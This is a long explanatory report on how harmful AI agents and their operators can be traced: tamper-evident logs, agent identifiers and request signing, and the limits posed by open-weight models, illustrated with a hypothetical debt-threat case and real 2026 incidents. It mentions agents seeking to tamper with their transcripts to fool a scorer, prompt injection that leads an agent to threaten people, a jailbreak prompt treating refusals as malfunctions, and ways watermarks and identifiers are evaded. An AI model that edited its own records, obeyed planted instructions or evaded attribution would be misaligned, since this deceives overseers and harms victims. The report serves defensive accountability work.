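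### Why an ordinary log is easy to change

All of this depends on the transcript being unaltered, and ordinary session logs are text files. *Lab Notes* points out that Claude Code's logs have no feature that prevents or reveals editing by someone who controls the computer. Brandt could delete line 1 or replace the word "threaten" with "remind". The agent might also have a reason to edit the transcript. Of the agents METR studied in the Hugging Face intrusion, at least 20% had expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, apparently to fool an automatic scorer rather than people.

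Investigators can compare the transcript with records that Brandt doesn't control. The provider may still have the text its model received, and the webmail service has the email. If the provider's copy contains "threaten" where Brandt's has "remind", someone changed his file. But the provider may have deleted its copy, so some researchers want harnesses to keep logs in which later changes can be detected without a second copy.

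### Linking the entries together

The usual technique is a hash chain, in which each new entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. The fingerprint is a short code that a hash function computes from the entry's text, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code.

Suppose the fingerprint of line 1 in Brandt's log is 7c2 (real ones are much longer). Line 2 contains 7c2, line 3 contains the fingerprint of line 2, and so on. If Brandt rewrites line 1, its fingerprint becomes e90, which no longer matches the 7c2 in line 2. But he can put e90 into line 2 and then recalculate every later fingerprint. The chain is consistent again, and the investigator sees nothing wrong.

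To prevent this, someone outside Brandt's control needs a copy of a fingerprint from before the change. If another organisation received the fingerprint of line 5 at 09:20 on 3 March, Brandt's rewritten log won't match it. The organisation doesn't have to see the log, because the fingerprint doesn't reveal the text. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about companies, saying that a tamper-evident log still requires trust in the operator if the operator also runs the log server. The outside record can come from a timestamping service, a public append-only log or a blockchain.

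Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a version that uses a blockchain. Sending out a fingerprint for every entry would be wasteful, so their software combines the fingerprints of a batch in pairs, combines the results in pairs and continues until only one remains. With 100 entries this takes seven rounds. To prove that an entry was in the batch, the operator shows it with seven other fingerprints and doesn't have to reveal the remaining entries. The software then links the batches:

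R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

H is the hash function, M_t is the combined fingerprint of batch t, and R_{t−1} is the value published for the previous batch. The symbol ‖ means that the software joins M_t and R_{t−1} before hashing them. Only R_t and the link to the previous value go on the blockchain. If someone removes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches the remaining batches.

The recorder added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the fingerprints of 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost $2.30. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different people different histories, with no false alarms. These detection results are what the mathematics predicts, so the tests mainly show that the software works as designed and that its overhead is low enough for use.

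Someone who takes over the computer can rewrite entries the recorder has made since its last publication. If an agent produces an entry every six seconds, a batch of 100 takes ten minutes, and an intruder who takes over just before publication can rewrite nearly all of it. From then on, the intruder can also record false events, which the software will protect like any other entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they don't guarantee the record is complete. If Brandt runs a command outside the recorder, the chain will be intact but won't include that command.

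A secure log also has to contain the right information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording the source and fingerprint of every piece of text that enters the model's context, and the tool call that fetched it. The harness would also record which constraints it kept or dropped when it shortened a conversation. In Keller's case, the first record would show that the instruction to threaten debtors came from a web page, and the second would show that the harness dropped the constraint "never threaten anyone". A thousand such records, at 512 bytes each, would take about half a megabyte, not counting the stored text.

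### When the suspects write the record

HANSARD, by Sardianos and colleagues, places the least trust in the log. It assumes that the agents may know an investigation will follow and that part of the logging system may collude with them. An agent could then write innocent-sounding explanations or communicate through a hidden channel, and a colluding recorder could leave entries out.

In their design, separate programs called witnesses, rather than the agents themselves, record activity at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory and the delegation of tasks. Each witness numbers its entries, links them in a hash chain and signs them with a key stored in protected hardware. The numbering addresses part of the completeness problem. If the witness for tool calls has entries 411 and 413 but not 412, an entry is missing, even if nobody can recover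 it. But the numbering can't reveal an action that goes through none of the five points, because no witness would have given it a number.

Before the system starts, the operator would also publish a signed statement listing which channels the witnesses cover and how long the records will last. A court could then tell whether missing evidence had ever existed.

HANSARD also addresses harm spread across interchangeable agents, like the three that Brandt might run. If agent 1 sent the threat, agent 2 would send it instead in a rerun without agent 1, which makes agent 1 seem not to be a cause. HANSARD proposes repeating the rerun with agents 2 and 3 kept inactive, as they were originally. No threat is sent in that rerun, so agent 1 counts as a cause.

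A second calculation shows that the group as a whole mattered. Let v be the probability that removing an agent, or several together, prevents the harm:

ρ = (v(all agents) − the sum of v for each agent alone) / v(all agents)

Removing all three of Brandt's agents prevents the threat, so v is 1 for the group. Removing any one alone doesn't, so v is 0 for each agent and ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If the agents instead formed a chain in which each had to do its part, removing any one would prevent the threat, so ρ would be (1 − 3)/1 = −2. A value near 1 therefore indicates that the harm came from the combination and that no single agent was decisive. Spreading the act over more agents would make this pattern clearer instead of hiding it.

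The measure can't show intent. Companies often run spare agents so that a service continues when one fails, and Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that this would look the same. The reruns require the same model version and settings, but a provider may change a hosted model without notice. In that case, the paper recommends making no causal claim.

HANSARD remains an untested proposal, and its authors don't know whether recording at all five points would be affordable in a busy system.

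Its rules for evidence are also strict. Unless someone set up sealed recording in advance, a finding can only be a hypothesis. By that standard, the OALABS transcripts would not count as evidence of who ordered the attacks, although the attacker had no apparent reason to forge a record that exposed him. Someone who sets up an agent to threaten people is unlikely to arrange sealed recording, so the rule makes more sense for companies that can plan ahead and may later dispute whose agent did what.

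## Would identifiers attached to agents make them traceable?

An agent identifier is a credential that an agent presents to the people and services it deals with, and that names the agent or points to its operator. It would give investigators a starting point that doesn't depend on the operator's logs, which he can edit if he expects an investigation, or on the provider's, which the provider may delete. If the agent that threatened Maria Keller had presented an identifier, she could have given it to the police the same day, like the number plate of a car that had hit her.

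To help Keller, an identifier would have to meet four conditions. It must name the particular agent, since thousands of others may run on the same model. It must lead to someone who can answer for the agent. Strangers must not be able to copy it onto their own agents. And Keller, or a service acting for her, must be able to check it without having dealt with the operator before.

The labels that agents already carry don't meet all four. A user-agent string, the line of text a program sends to identify itself to a website, is easy to fake. A network address may belong to a cloud company that rents it to one customer after another. An API key identifies a customer only to the service that issued it.

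### Naming the agent and its operator

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one agent with its own history. The paper focuses on instances because two instances of the same system can behave quite differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would contain a unique string and could link to information such as past incidents and the IDs of any agents the instance had started.

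The links between agents would help most in an investigation. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent creates several sub-agents at different providers to make scam calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record. After victims complain, the police follow the IDs to the providers and then to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing network addresses, so the IDs would mainly save time. A user could also break the links by copying text from one session into a new one by hand.

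An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one and claim that a reputable company issued it, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent the first, and a digital signature from the issuer prevents the second. To prevent the third, the issuer has to bind the ID to each of the agent's outputs, so that nobody can detach it and use it elsewhere.

The recipient doesn't have to see the operator's name. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when necessary, much as internet companies identify subscribers in criminal investigations. They don't say who could ask for the name or on what grounds.

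A more detailed design comes from South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It extends OpenID Connect, a standard for logging in to one service with an account at another, and uses three tokens, or signed digital statements:

- The user's ID token comes from the company that manages his login and contains information about him.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent and can include a unique identifier.
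- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

Suppose Brandt gives his agent these tokens so that it can use an online invoicing service. The service can check that it is dealing with an agent, that the agent acts for Brandt and that he has allowed it to send reminders. If the agent then sends Keller a threat through the service, Brandt will find it hard to deny that the agent was his. The tokens would show what he had authorised, but not that he ordered the threat.

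This gets more complicated when agents pass work to other agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the same standard, requires the recipient to check every step in the chain of delegation. It also forbids agents to pass on more permissions than they have. If Brandt's agent may only send reminders, it can't give its helper the right to change invoices.

All of this relies on digital keys, and an ordinary key proves only that someone has it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying an agent to its operator's biometric data and to the exact program it runs. A thief who copied an agent's files, as the attacker in the OALABS case did with a developer's Claude Code installation, would then have trouble passing as the owner. The project has a working prototype. The scheme would presumably help less against prompt injection, because planted text can redirect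 an agent without changing its operator or its program.

### Following one signed request

A simpler mechanism, Web Bot Auth, is already in use. The draft standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes it.

Suppose that Keller's threat had arrived through the contact form on her shop's website instead of by email. Brandt's agent used a hosted browser from an invented company, Tern, which signs the requests its browsers send. The process would go as follows:

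1. Tern creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which can only check them, in a directory at a fixed address on its website.
2. When the agent submits the form, Tern's software adds three lines to the request. The first gives the address of the directory. The second lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the times at which it was created and will expire, and a fingerprint of the key. The third is the signature, which the software computes from the listed parts with the private key.
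3. Keller's web server reads the address and fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy. It picks the key with the matching fingerprint.
4. The server assembles the listed parts from the request it received and checks the signature against them. If anyone has changed a covered part, the check fails.
5. If the check succeeds, the server can record the request under Tern's directory address and apply whatever rule Keller has set for Tern.

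A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at Tern's address signed the covered parts. It doesn't prove who operated the agent, or whether that person meant well or had permission to make the request.

The signature may not even prove that the threat was in the request. It only has to cover the website's name and the directory address. If it covers nothing else, anyone who intercepted the signed request could reuse the signature to send Keller a different message until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. The technical blog post *web-bot-auth* reports that Cloudflare, which protects websites, recommends about a minute.

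A signer can sign more than the draft requires. OpenAI's browsing agent also signs the page address and the type of request, according to Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*. To protect the text in the form, Tern would have to add a fingerprint of that text and sign it too. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and contain no such text. But in a dispute over who sent a threat, the text would be the most important part to have signed.

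Careless checking could also implicate Tern in something it didn't do. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at his own address and sends Keller's server a normal signed request, so that the server stores the key. He then sends a threat signed with the same key but gives Tern's address. If the server looks up keys by fingerprint alone, it finds the attacker's key, accepts the signature and attributes the threat to Tern. Tern can't detect this because the server never contacts its directory. The draft therefore requires servers to look up the address and the key together.

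Even a correct check identifies only Tern. This is deliberate, as the draft advises against tying a key to an individual so that websites can't use it to track people. Cloudflare also expects the platform, not the user, to sign for agents in its "signed agents" category, which ordinary users direct. The police would know to ask Tern which customer's agent had submitted Keller's form at 09:14, but Tern might not have kept the record they would need to reach Brandt.

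The following table compares the main options with the four conditions.

| Credential | Names one agent? | Leads to | Can someone else use it? | Can a stranger check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | No | Whoever it claims | Yes, by typing it | No |
| Published network addresses | No | The company that published them | Possibly, if customers share them | Yes |
| Signed web request | Usually not | The service that holds the key | Until it expires, or if the key is stolen | Yes |
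| Delegation tokens | Yes | The user | If the keys are stolen | Yes, if it trusts the login company |

### Standards and adoption in 2026

Web Bot Auth is still a draft and may change. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, were circulating it as an individual proposal in August 2026. In September it became a working group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft does not cover delegation. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, no technical standard covers a delegation from start to finish, and the United States has no federal law on AI identity.

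NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing standards, such as OpenID Connect, to agents (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). They also asked basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last for one task or be permanent. They received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk scheduled for November. NIST now plans to demonstrate how organisations can identify and authorise agents. But in mid-November its project page still listed the project as soliciting comments (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*; "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence").

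The project will be of little use to Keller at first, because Booth and colleagues concentrate on agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agents and the systems they use. They exclude external agents from untrusted sources from the first phase, and leave public-facing and individual agents for possible later work. Starting inside companies is reasonable because the problem is easier there: a company can give every one of its agents a credential and refuse any agent without one.

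The best count of adoption comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which examined 30 agent products. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Seven products published a stable user-agent string and a range of network addresses, which give websites a less secure way to recognise them. Six imitated an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. One of these, BrowserUse, advertised that its agent could get past systems that block bots and browse "like a human". For 21 of the 30 products, the index found no documented default for telling people they were dealing with an AI.

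These figures count products, not visits, so they don't show what share of agent traffic is signed. ChatGPT Agent may account for far more visits than a smaller product. The index also describes the 2025 market, and adoption may have grown since. Cloudflare gives its own URL Scanner, a tool that inspects web pages, as an example of a service that signs its requests.

Checking signatures has progressed further than making them, and a few companies can turn on checking for many websites at once. *web-bot-auth* lists Cloudflare, the hosting company Vercel and, since November 2025, Amazon's web firewall among the services that verify signatures. A website owner who uses one of these may not have to write any code. But checking helps an investigator only if the agent's platform signed the agent's requests.

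### Will the wrong people identify themselves?

Critics of identifiers point out that an operator with bad intentions will leave them off. Meunier and Major do not claim that Web Bot Auth prevents this. They write that it "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". They add that a missing signature does not show whether the sender is a person, an old program or an agent. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another.

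A dishonest operator could also steal an identifier. If a thief copied Tern's private key, his requests would look like Tern's. The draft provides no way to revoke a key. Tern can remove it from the directory, but a website that has already saved a copy of the directory may keep accepting the key until the copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. The more people trust identifiers, the more such a theft harms the innocent owner. Chan and colleagues warn against treating an ID as the only or conclusive evidence.

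Identifiers also burden honest operators. An operator has to submit the address of its bot's key directory and wait for approval before Cloudflare treats the bot's requests as verified, according to Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation. This is easy for a large company, but a hobbyist who runs OpenClaw on an old laptop may not know how to do it. If many websites rely on Cloudflare's list, Cloudflare also gains a lot of power over which agents can use the web. Cloudflare has proposed a format for lists that anyone can publish, and PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that a website can combine several.

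Registration could be made much easier. *IDs for AI Systems* takes as its model Let's Encrypt, a service that automated the issuing of security certificates for websites. But an identifier that anyone can get in a minute without proof of identity doesn't lead to anyone in particular. Brandt could get a new one for every threat. If the issuer checks passports, the identifier becomes much more useful to the police, but the hobbyist has to hand over a passport to run a harmless agent. Some model providers already do such checks for certain accounts, so linking the identifier to the provider account might avoid a second check.

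### Where a recipient can insist

Supporters reply that websites and other services don't need dishonest operators to cooperate, because they can refuse or restrict agents that lack identifiers. Chan and colleagues would apply this first to large payments and to services for contacting people, such as telephone lines. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also proposes separate channels for agents, with simpler pages and higher limits. Operators would use these channels because their agents would work better there, and services could require an identifier for entry.

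Requiring identifiers works best where software is the only expected visitor. An invoicing company that offers an interface for programs can reject every call that lacks a valid token without affecting human customers. Banks can also require identifiers, since nobody expects to transfer money anonymously. But a bank usually knows the account holder already, so the identifier would be useful for establishing which of the holder's agents made the transfer and whether it was acting within its permissions.

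An ordinary website has a harder choice, because its human visitors don't sign their requests. It can refuse all unsigned requests and lose those visitors, or it can try to detect unsigned agents and refuse only them. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) offers a system for fingerprinting web agents, and such systems may improve, but when most visitors are people, even a low error rate can block many of them. Suppose a site has 10,000 visits a day: 9,500 by people, 300 by signed agents and 200 by unsigned ones. If its detector catches 80% of the unsigned agents and wrongly flags 2% of the people, the site turns away 160 agents and 190 people.

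A softer rule would slow suspicious visitors down instead of refusing them. This limits the harm to people flagged by mistake, and it can ruin a scheme that depends on thousands of messages. It would not have stopped the threat to Keller, which was a single message and so below any sensible limit.

Rules that rely on agents to describe themselves are weaker still. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a file, agents.txt, in which a website sets different terms for personal agents, subscribers' agents and programs that collect training data. It describes these terms as enforceable because each request would state what the agent is trying to do. The example file has an entry refusing malicious bots, but a malicious bot could avoid refusal by claiming to be a personal agent, since the file doesn't require personal agents to authenticate themselves.

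Excluding agents that lack identifiers is particularly hard with email. Keller has to accept messages from strangers, because some of them want to buy bicycles. She can't demand an identifier from all of them, and the text alone won't reliably show which messages an agent wrote. The webmail service that sent the threat is better placed to act. It could watch for automated use and require an identifier before allowing it, or at least keep a record of who opened the account. But Brandt could choose a service that does neither, or run his own mail server. If Keller's mail service blocked every sender that didn't require identifiers for agents, it would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

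An exposed server also can't enforce an identifier requirement, because an intruder can bypass the check. A company may require a signature at its main point of entry and still have a forgotten test machine with a flaw that lets anyone use it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face posed as real users, so a rule that agents must identify themselves would have helped only if the company had noticed that those users were agents.

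The same case shows how identifiers could help when the operator is honest. If OpenAI had signed everything that left its test environment, Hugging Face might have known whom to call on the first day. But a relay such as the screenshot service the agents used makes its own request, so any signature on it would have been the service's. And the agents weren't supposed to reach the internet, so OpenAI may have had no reason to sign requests from that environment.

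Identifiers are therefore more likely to help trace accidents than crimes. If a company's customer service agent starts to harass people, the company will probably have left the agent's identifier in place, and those people could use it to get the agent stopped.

### Can the identifiers stay anonymous?

Some people have good reasons not to identify themselves. An employee might use an agent to send a newspaper evidence of fraud at work, and would be in danger if the agent's messages were traced to her. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that a loss of anonymity, or even the threat of it, can discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment. Supporters of identifiers answer that an identifier can be a pseudonym. The newspaper would see a number, and the intermediary would reveal the name behind it only after a court order.

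Having an intermediary hold the employee's name may not keep the employee anonymous. If the employee's agent shows the same number everywhere, websites can use it to track the agent, as they do with cookies. They might find that the agent that contacted the newspaper also booked a dentist's appointment in a small town and read about one particular company, and then guess who the employee is without a court order. A thief could also get the name by breaking into the intermediary's database, and a government might force the intermediary to open it.

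Showing a different number to each service would reduce the tracking. South and colleagues also discuss credentials that let a user disclose only selected facts, for example that a real person is responsible for the agent. With different numbers, though, two victims of the same agent couldn't tell that they were dealing with one operator. Only the intermediary could connect the numbers, which would make its database more useful to investigators and to anyone else who wanted the data.

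A canary avoids much of this conflict because an authority plants it only after an incident, so no agent has to register beforehand. But tracing an agent with a canary requires the provider's logs, whereas an identifier can remain useful after the provider has deleted every prompt. The intermediary would have to keep only a number and a name, which reveal far less than a stored conversation unless someone combines them with the records of the services the agent visited.

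A general duty to identify agents would be hard to justify now. It would expose the employee and inconvenience the hobbyist, and Brandt could still send an email without an identifier. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments in areas where agents can do serious damage, and want agents without IDs to keep some access to services. A payment service, for example, might set a low spending limit for unidentified agents and a higher one for agents whose operators a court could find.

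## What remains when an anonymous operator runs an open-weight model?

Brandt, the suspect in Maria Keller's case, could have made himself harder to trace by downloading an open-weight model and running it on his own computer. The police would then find no provider account, and no company would have a log of his agent's prompts and answers. The threat would also lack a provider's watermark, because Brandt would control the software that adds watermarks.

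Keller could still get a canary to the agent by putting an invented case number in a reply, but the only record of it would be on Brandt's disk, so it could no longer lead the police to him. If they seized his computer for some other reason and found the case number in a transcript, it would confirm their suspicion by showing that this installation had read Keller's reply.

Evidence that doesn't come from a model provider is unaffected. The webmail service has the same sign-up details and login records whichever model wrote the email, and OpenClaw writes the same files to disk. An investigator can still compare the email's style with samples from known models, though unlisted variants of open models make that less reliable.

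### Own computer, rented machine or hosting company

How much evidence disappears depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Account | Prompts and answers | Main lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own hardware | None | Only on the operator's disk | The mailbox or other accounts the agent used |
| A rented machine | With the computing company | On the rented disk, until the operator deletes them | Payments, logins and network addresses |
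| A company that hosts open models | With the host | With the host, if it stores them | The host's records, if the law can reach them |

Running the model at home gives the operator the most privacy but limits the choice of model. If each parameter takes one byte, a model with 9 billion parameters needs about 9 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good gaming graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each. Few people have that hardware at home, so an operator who wants to run the largest open models usually has to rent it.

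A company that rents out machines knows who pays, which network addresses the customer logs in from and when the machine was running, but it normally doesn't see the prompts. While the rental lasts, the disk may contain the model, the harness and the transcripts, and police with a warrant could have the company copy it. They have to be quick, because an operator can delete a rented machine in seconds.

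An operator who runs an open model through a hosting company is an ordinary customer with an account. Chocron and colleagues include such companies in their canary protocol and name OpenRouter and Fireworks AI as examples. The host could search its logs for a canary or add a watermark. But Together AI and Fireworks generally don't store prompts by default, and a host may not respond to police from another country. A Chinese investigator, for example, can presumably get records far more easily than a German one can from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights and also sells access to them.

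Some operators run open models on machines they have broken into. Google's threat researchers describe a Chinese espionage group, UNC6508, that enters organisations' cloud environments and installs open models there. According to the Israeli news site ynet, the victim pays for the computing, and the group avoids the monitoring that commercial providers apply to their own interfaces. SecurityBrief US reports another intrusion that Google investigated, in which someone used an exposed access token to enter a company's cloud account, switched on AI services, started machines and requested a larger quota of graphics processors. In such cases, the cloud provider's records lead to the victim, as they do when someone steals access to a hosted model. The intruder's login addresses may be the only records that point elsewhere.

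### What the operator gives up

An operator who avoids closed models has to accept a weaker model, though open-weight models may soon match today's best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. That estimate predates every model released in 2026. It is also based on general benchmark scores, so the gap in hacking ability could be wider or narrower.

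For many harmful tasks the gap hardly matters. Any recent small model can write a threatening email about 900 euros. Hacking is harder, but the agent in Chocron and colleagues' hacking tests solved some of its practice tasks with a model that would fit on a home computer. An operator may need a better model to break into a particular well-defended company, but perhaps not to attack whichever of a thousand websites has a weak spot.

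### Marks in the published weights

A developer can try to build a watermark into the weights before publishing them, so that every copy of the model produces marked text no matter what software runs it.

One way to build a watermark into an open-weight model is to train it to imitate another model's watermarked output. Gu, Li and colleagues tried this in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). Their models learned to favour the same words as the watermarked model, and a detector easily recognised their text. But further training on ordinary text removed the watermark.

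*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark made by changing the weights directly. The developer adds a small secret amount to the model's score for each token, positive for some tokens and negative for others, and stores these amounts in the published weights. For example, "settle" might permanently get a slightly higher score and "pay" a slightly lower one. A detector with the secret list adds up the amounts for the tokens in a text. The total tends to be close to zero for unrelated text and well above zero for the model's own text.

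This watermark was hard to destroy by damaging the weights at random. By the time detection had fallen to 50%, the model's text scored 0 out of 100 for quality. However, the researchers tested it on two small, fairly old models, and their proof that nobody can remove the watermark depends on assumptions about what an attacker knows.

Random damage is also a poor stand-in for what people do to open models. They fine-tune them for a task, merge them with other models, or compress them to fit on a cheaper machine, while making sure the result still works well. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested existing watermarks against such changes in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* and concluded that none was durable. A watermark can therefore disappear even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Brandt might choose a version of a model that a stranger had fine-tuned to refuse less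 often, and that fine-tuning might have weakened a watermark the stranger didn't know existed.

Fingerprints planted in the weights seem to last better. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 11 models to give a fixed answer to a secret phrase. The models otherwise behaved normally, and the response survived later fine-tuning in their tests. They wanted to let a developer prove that somebody else's product contained its model. An investigator could use the same method by having Keller include the phrase in a reply, provided the developer disclosed the phrase and the harness passed along both the phrase and the answer.

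Even a watermark that always survived would identify only the model, because every download contains the same weights and Brandt's copy carries the same mark as everyone else's. A closed provider's watermark at least shows the police which company may have logs, but the developer of an open model has no logs of what people do with it on their own computers. The developer could put a different mark in each download, but it would then have to check who was downloading, and one person could pass a copy to thousands of others. The mark would be most useful after investigators seized Brandt's computer, when they could check whether the threat came from the same model as the one on it.

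### Four operators and how they came to light

Investigators have learned about criminals' agents mostly from servers left open to the internet. In four cases from 2026, such servers revealed a lot about the attack but little about who carried it out.

| Case | How researchers found it | Where the model ran | What they published about the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | The agent opened its operator's home directory to the internet | With DeepSeek, through its hosted interface | Two aliases and a city |
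| Cairn, most active user | A search for exposed copies of the software | Apparently with hosted services | A language |
| Operation Snowball | A routine search for open directories | Not established | A language and a probable origin |
| exploit_agent | An exposed staging server | Partly with providers, partly on local models | Nobody, apart from comments in Russian |

The Hermes Agent case exposed the most about its operator. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an operator who controlled an agent through the messaging service Telegram. In response to one command, the agent started a file server in the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder, which published the operator's settings, API keys, command history and session logs. The operator had otherwise been careful, emptying folders after use and sending Claude Code and Codex traffic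 through a third-party proxy to make it harder to trace.

The operator didn't take the same care with the main model. The agent called DeepSeek through the company's own interface, so DeepSeek presumably had a record of the operator's account and perhaps logs of the attacks. Unit 42 instead relied on the operator's public work on GitHub, which was a tool for collecting news of software flaws. It concluded that the operator was based in Zhuhai in southern China, but published no legal name. OpenAI, the closed-model provider, told Unit 42 that its safety systems had already disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign.

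In October, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source platform for running groups of agents. *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes how he quietly watched the attackers work. The most active one, a Chinese speaker, gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 characters and left them to attack online shops. The campaign appeared to use DeepSeek and Claude Code, and Fagerland estimated that the tokens were worth about $5,000, or $50 for each successful break-in.

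This crime was unusually visible while it was in progress. Reuters identified the victims, including the farm machinery maker Deere, from the attacker's Cairn activity. Yet the public learned nothing about the attacker except their language. Anthropic may be able to learn more if the attacker used Claude Code, since it would have a record of the account and possibly flagged prompts. But the account could belong to a reseller or to someone whose login the attacker had stolen.

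Malbear Labs, a non-profit group that studies malicious software, published its findings on Operation Snowball on 8 November. In that operation, an agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecoms company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attacker's open directory contained more than 70 session transcripts. The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, with a prompt of about 78,000 characters that included an instruction to treat any refusal as a malfunction.

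Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* reports that Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, found a version of the model with its safety restrictions removed on a suspicious server. The restrictions had been overcome with a prompt, so the attacker could have run the model on that server or sent the prompt to DeepSeek or another company that hosts the model. If a hosting company processed the sessions and kept its logs, investigators could find them by searching for almost any sentence from the very long prompt. They would have no company logs to search if the model ran on the attacker's own machine.

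Malbear considered the activity consistent with an operator of Chinese origin and did not connect it to a government. The transcripts revealed little about the operator, who mostly set targets and wrote messages such as "Go on" and "Stop". In the OALABS case, by contrast, the attacker chatted with Claude about his résumé. An agent that works alone for two weeks records far more about the attack than a human hacker would, but its operator has fewer occasions to reveal anything personal.

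Only the last of the four cases definitely involved locally run models. Google described it on 16 November in *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, an edition of its AI Threat Tracker. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that exploit_agent compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looked for the flaw the update had fixed, wrote an attack and ran it. Its server was connected to several local models and several leading commercial ones.

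NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not name the operator or say how many organisations the operator had attacked. A configuration file contained comments in Russian, one of which labelled the API keys for the commercial models. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* rightly warns that the comments are not reliable evidence of where the operator comes from. People copy configuration files from each other, a model can write comments in any language, and someone who expects to lose a server can leave a false clue on it. The API keys are a better lead because each belongs to an account, so the local models hid only part of this operator's activity.

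Language is slightly better evidence in the Snowball case, because the operator's own messages to the agent were in Chinese over many sessions, but it still leaves more than a billion possible operators.

### Only careless operators appear on the list

Researchers found all four operators because of an exposed server, so the cases can't show how many others left nothing exposed. They are not evidence that criminals rarely run their own models, or that those who do usually leave their servers open.

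Several other finds came about the same way. CloudSEK, a security company, traced thefts from cryptocurrency wallets to a server whose home folder, containing well over 100,000 files, was open for anyone to browse. In May, Trend Micro found the complete working environment of a lone operator of an influence campaign. In Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), Google describes a server that exposed an OpenClaw folder and an agent's memory files, and soon afterwards became a dashboard for more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys.

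A list of criminals found through exposed servers can understate the share who run their own models. Suppose 800 criminals use hosted models and 10% of them expose a server, while 200 run their own models and 2% of them do. Researchers would find 80 of the first group and 4 of the second, so about 5% of the known operators would be running their own models, although the true share is 20%.

One technical reason to expect such a difference is that researchers find open directories by scanning the internet for machines that accept connections from anyone. A rented server does this by default, but a home computer usually sits behind a router that blocks such connections. An operator running a model on a home computer could make the same mistake as the Hermes Agent operator without anyone outside the house noticing. Cases like this, where attribution is hardest, are therefore also the least likely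 to become known.

The list may also get shorter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google's researchers observed attackers who use agent frameworks currently putting speed ahead of stealth and leaving recognisable traces. The researchers expect stealth to increase.

The public record is also biased in the other direction, because it understates what the police could find out. Each of those servers had an owner or a tenant, but Fagerland, Malbear and Unit 42 are private researchers. They can read what is on an open server but can't order the hosting company to name its customer. An investigation with legal powers should find at least as much as they published.

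### What an operator still has to buy, open or get right

Running a model privately hides the writing of a threat, but the operator still has to send it. Brandt needs an email account to do that, and its login records may lead to him.

Agents that work on a large scale need many such accounts, so their operators buy services from suppliers. Google found a contractor building a platform to run more than 100,000 social media accounts through cloud phone farms, which are racks of real phones that people rent and control over the internet. New accounts first went through a period of simulated scrolling and browsing to make them look human. An investigator who found one account might trace it to the phone farm, and from there find the contractor's payments and the other accounts.

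A registrar that sells a domain name for a fake company website also records a payment and some contact details. The contact details are often false, but if one person has paid for 30 fake websites with the same card or cryptocurrency wallet, identifying the payer for one website identifies the payer for all 30.

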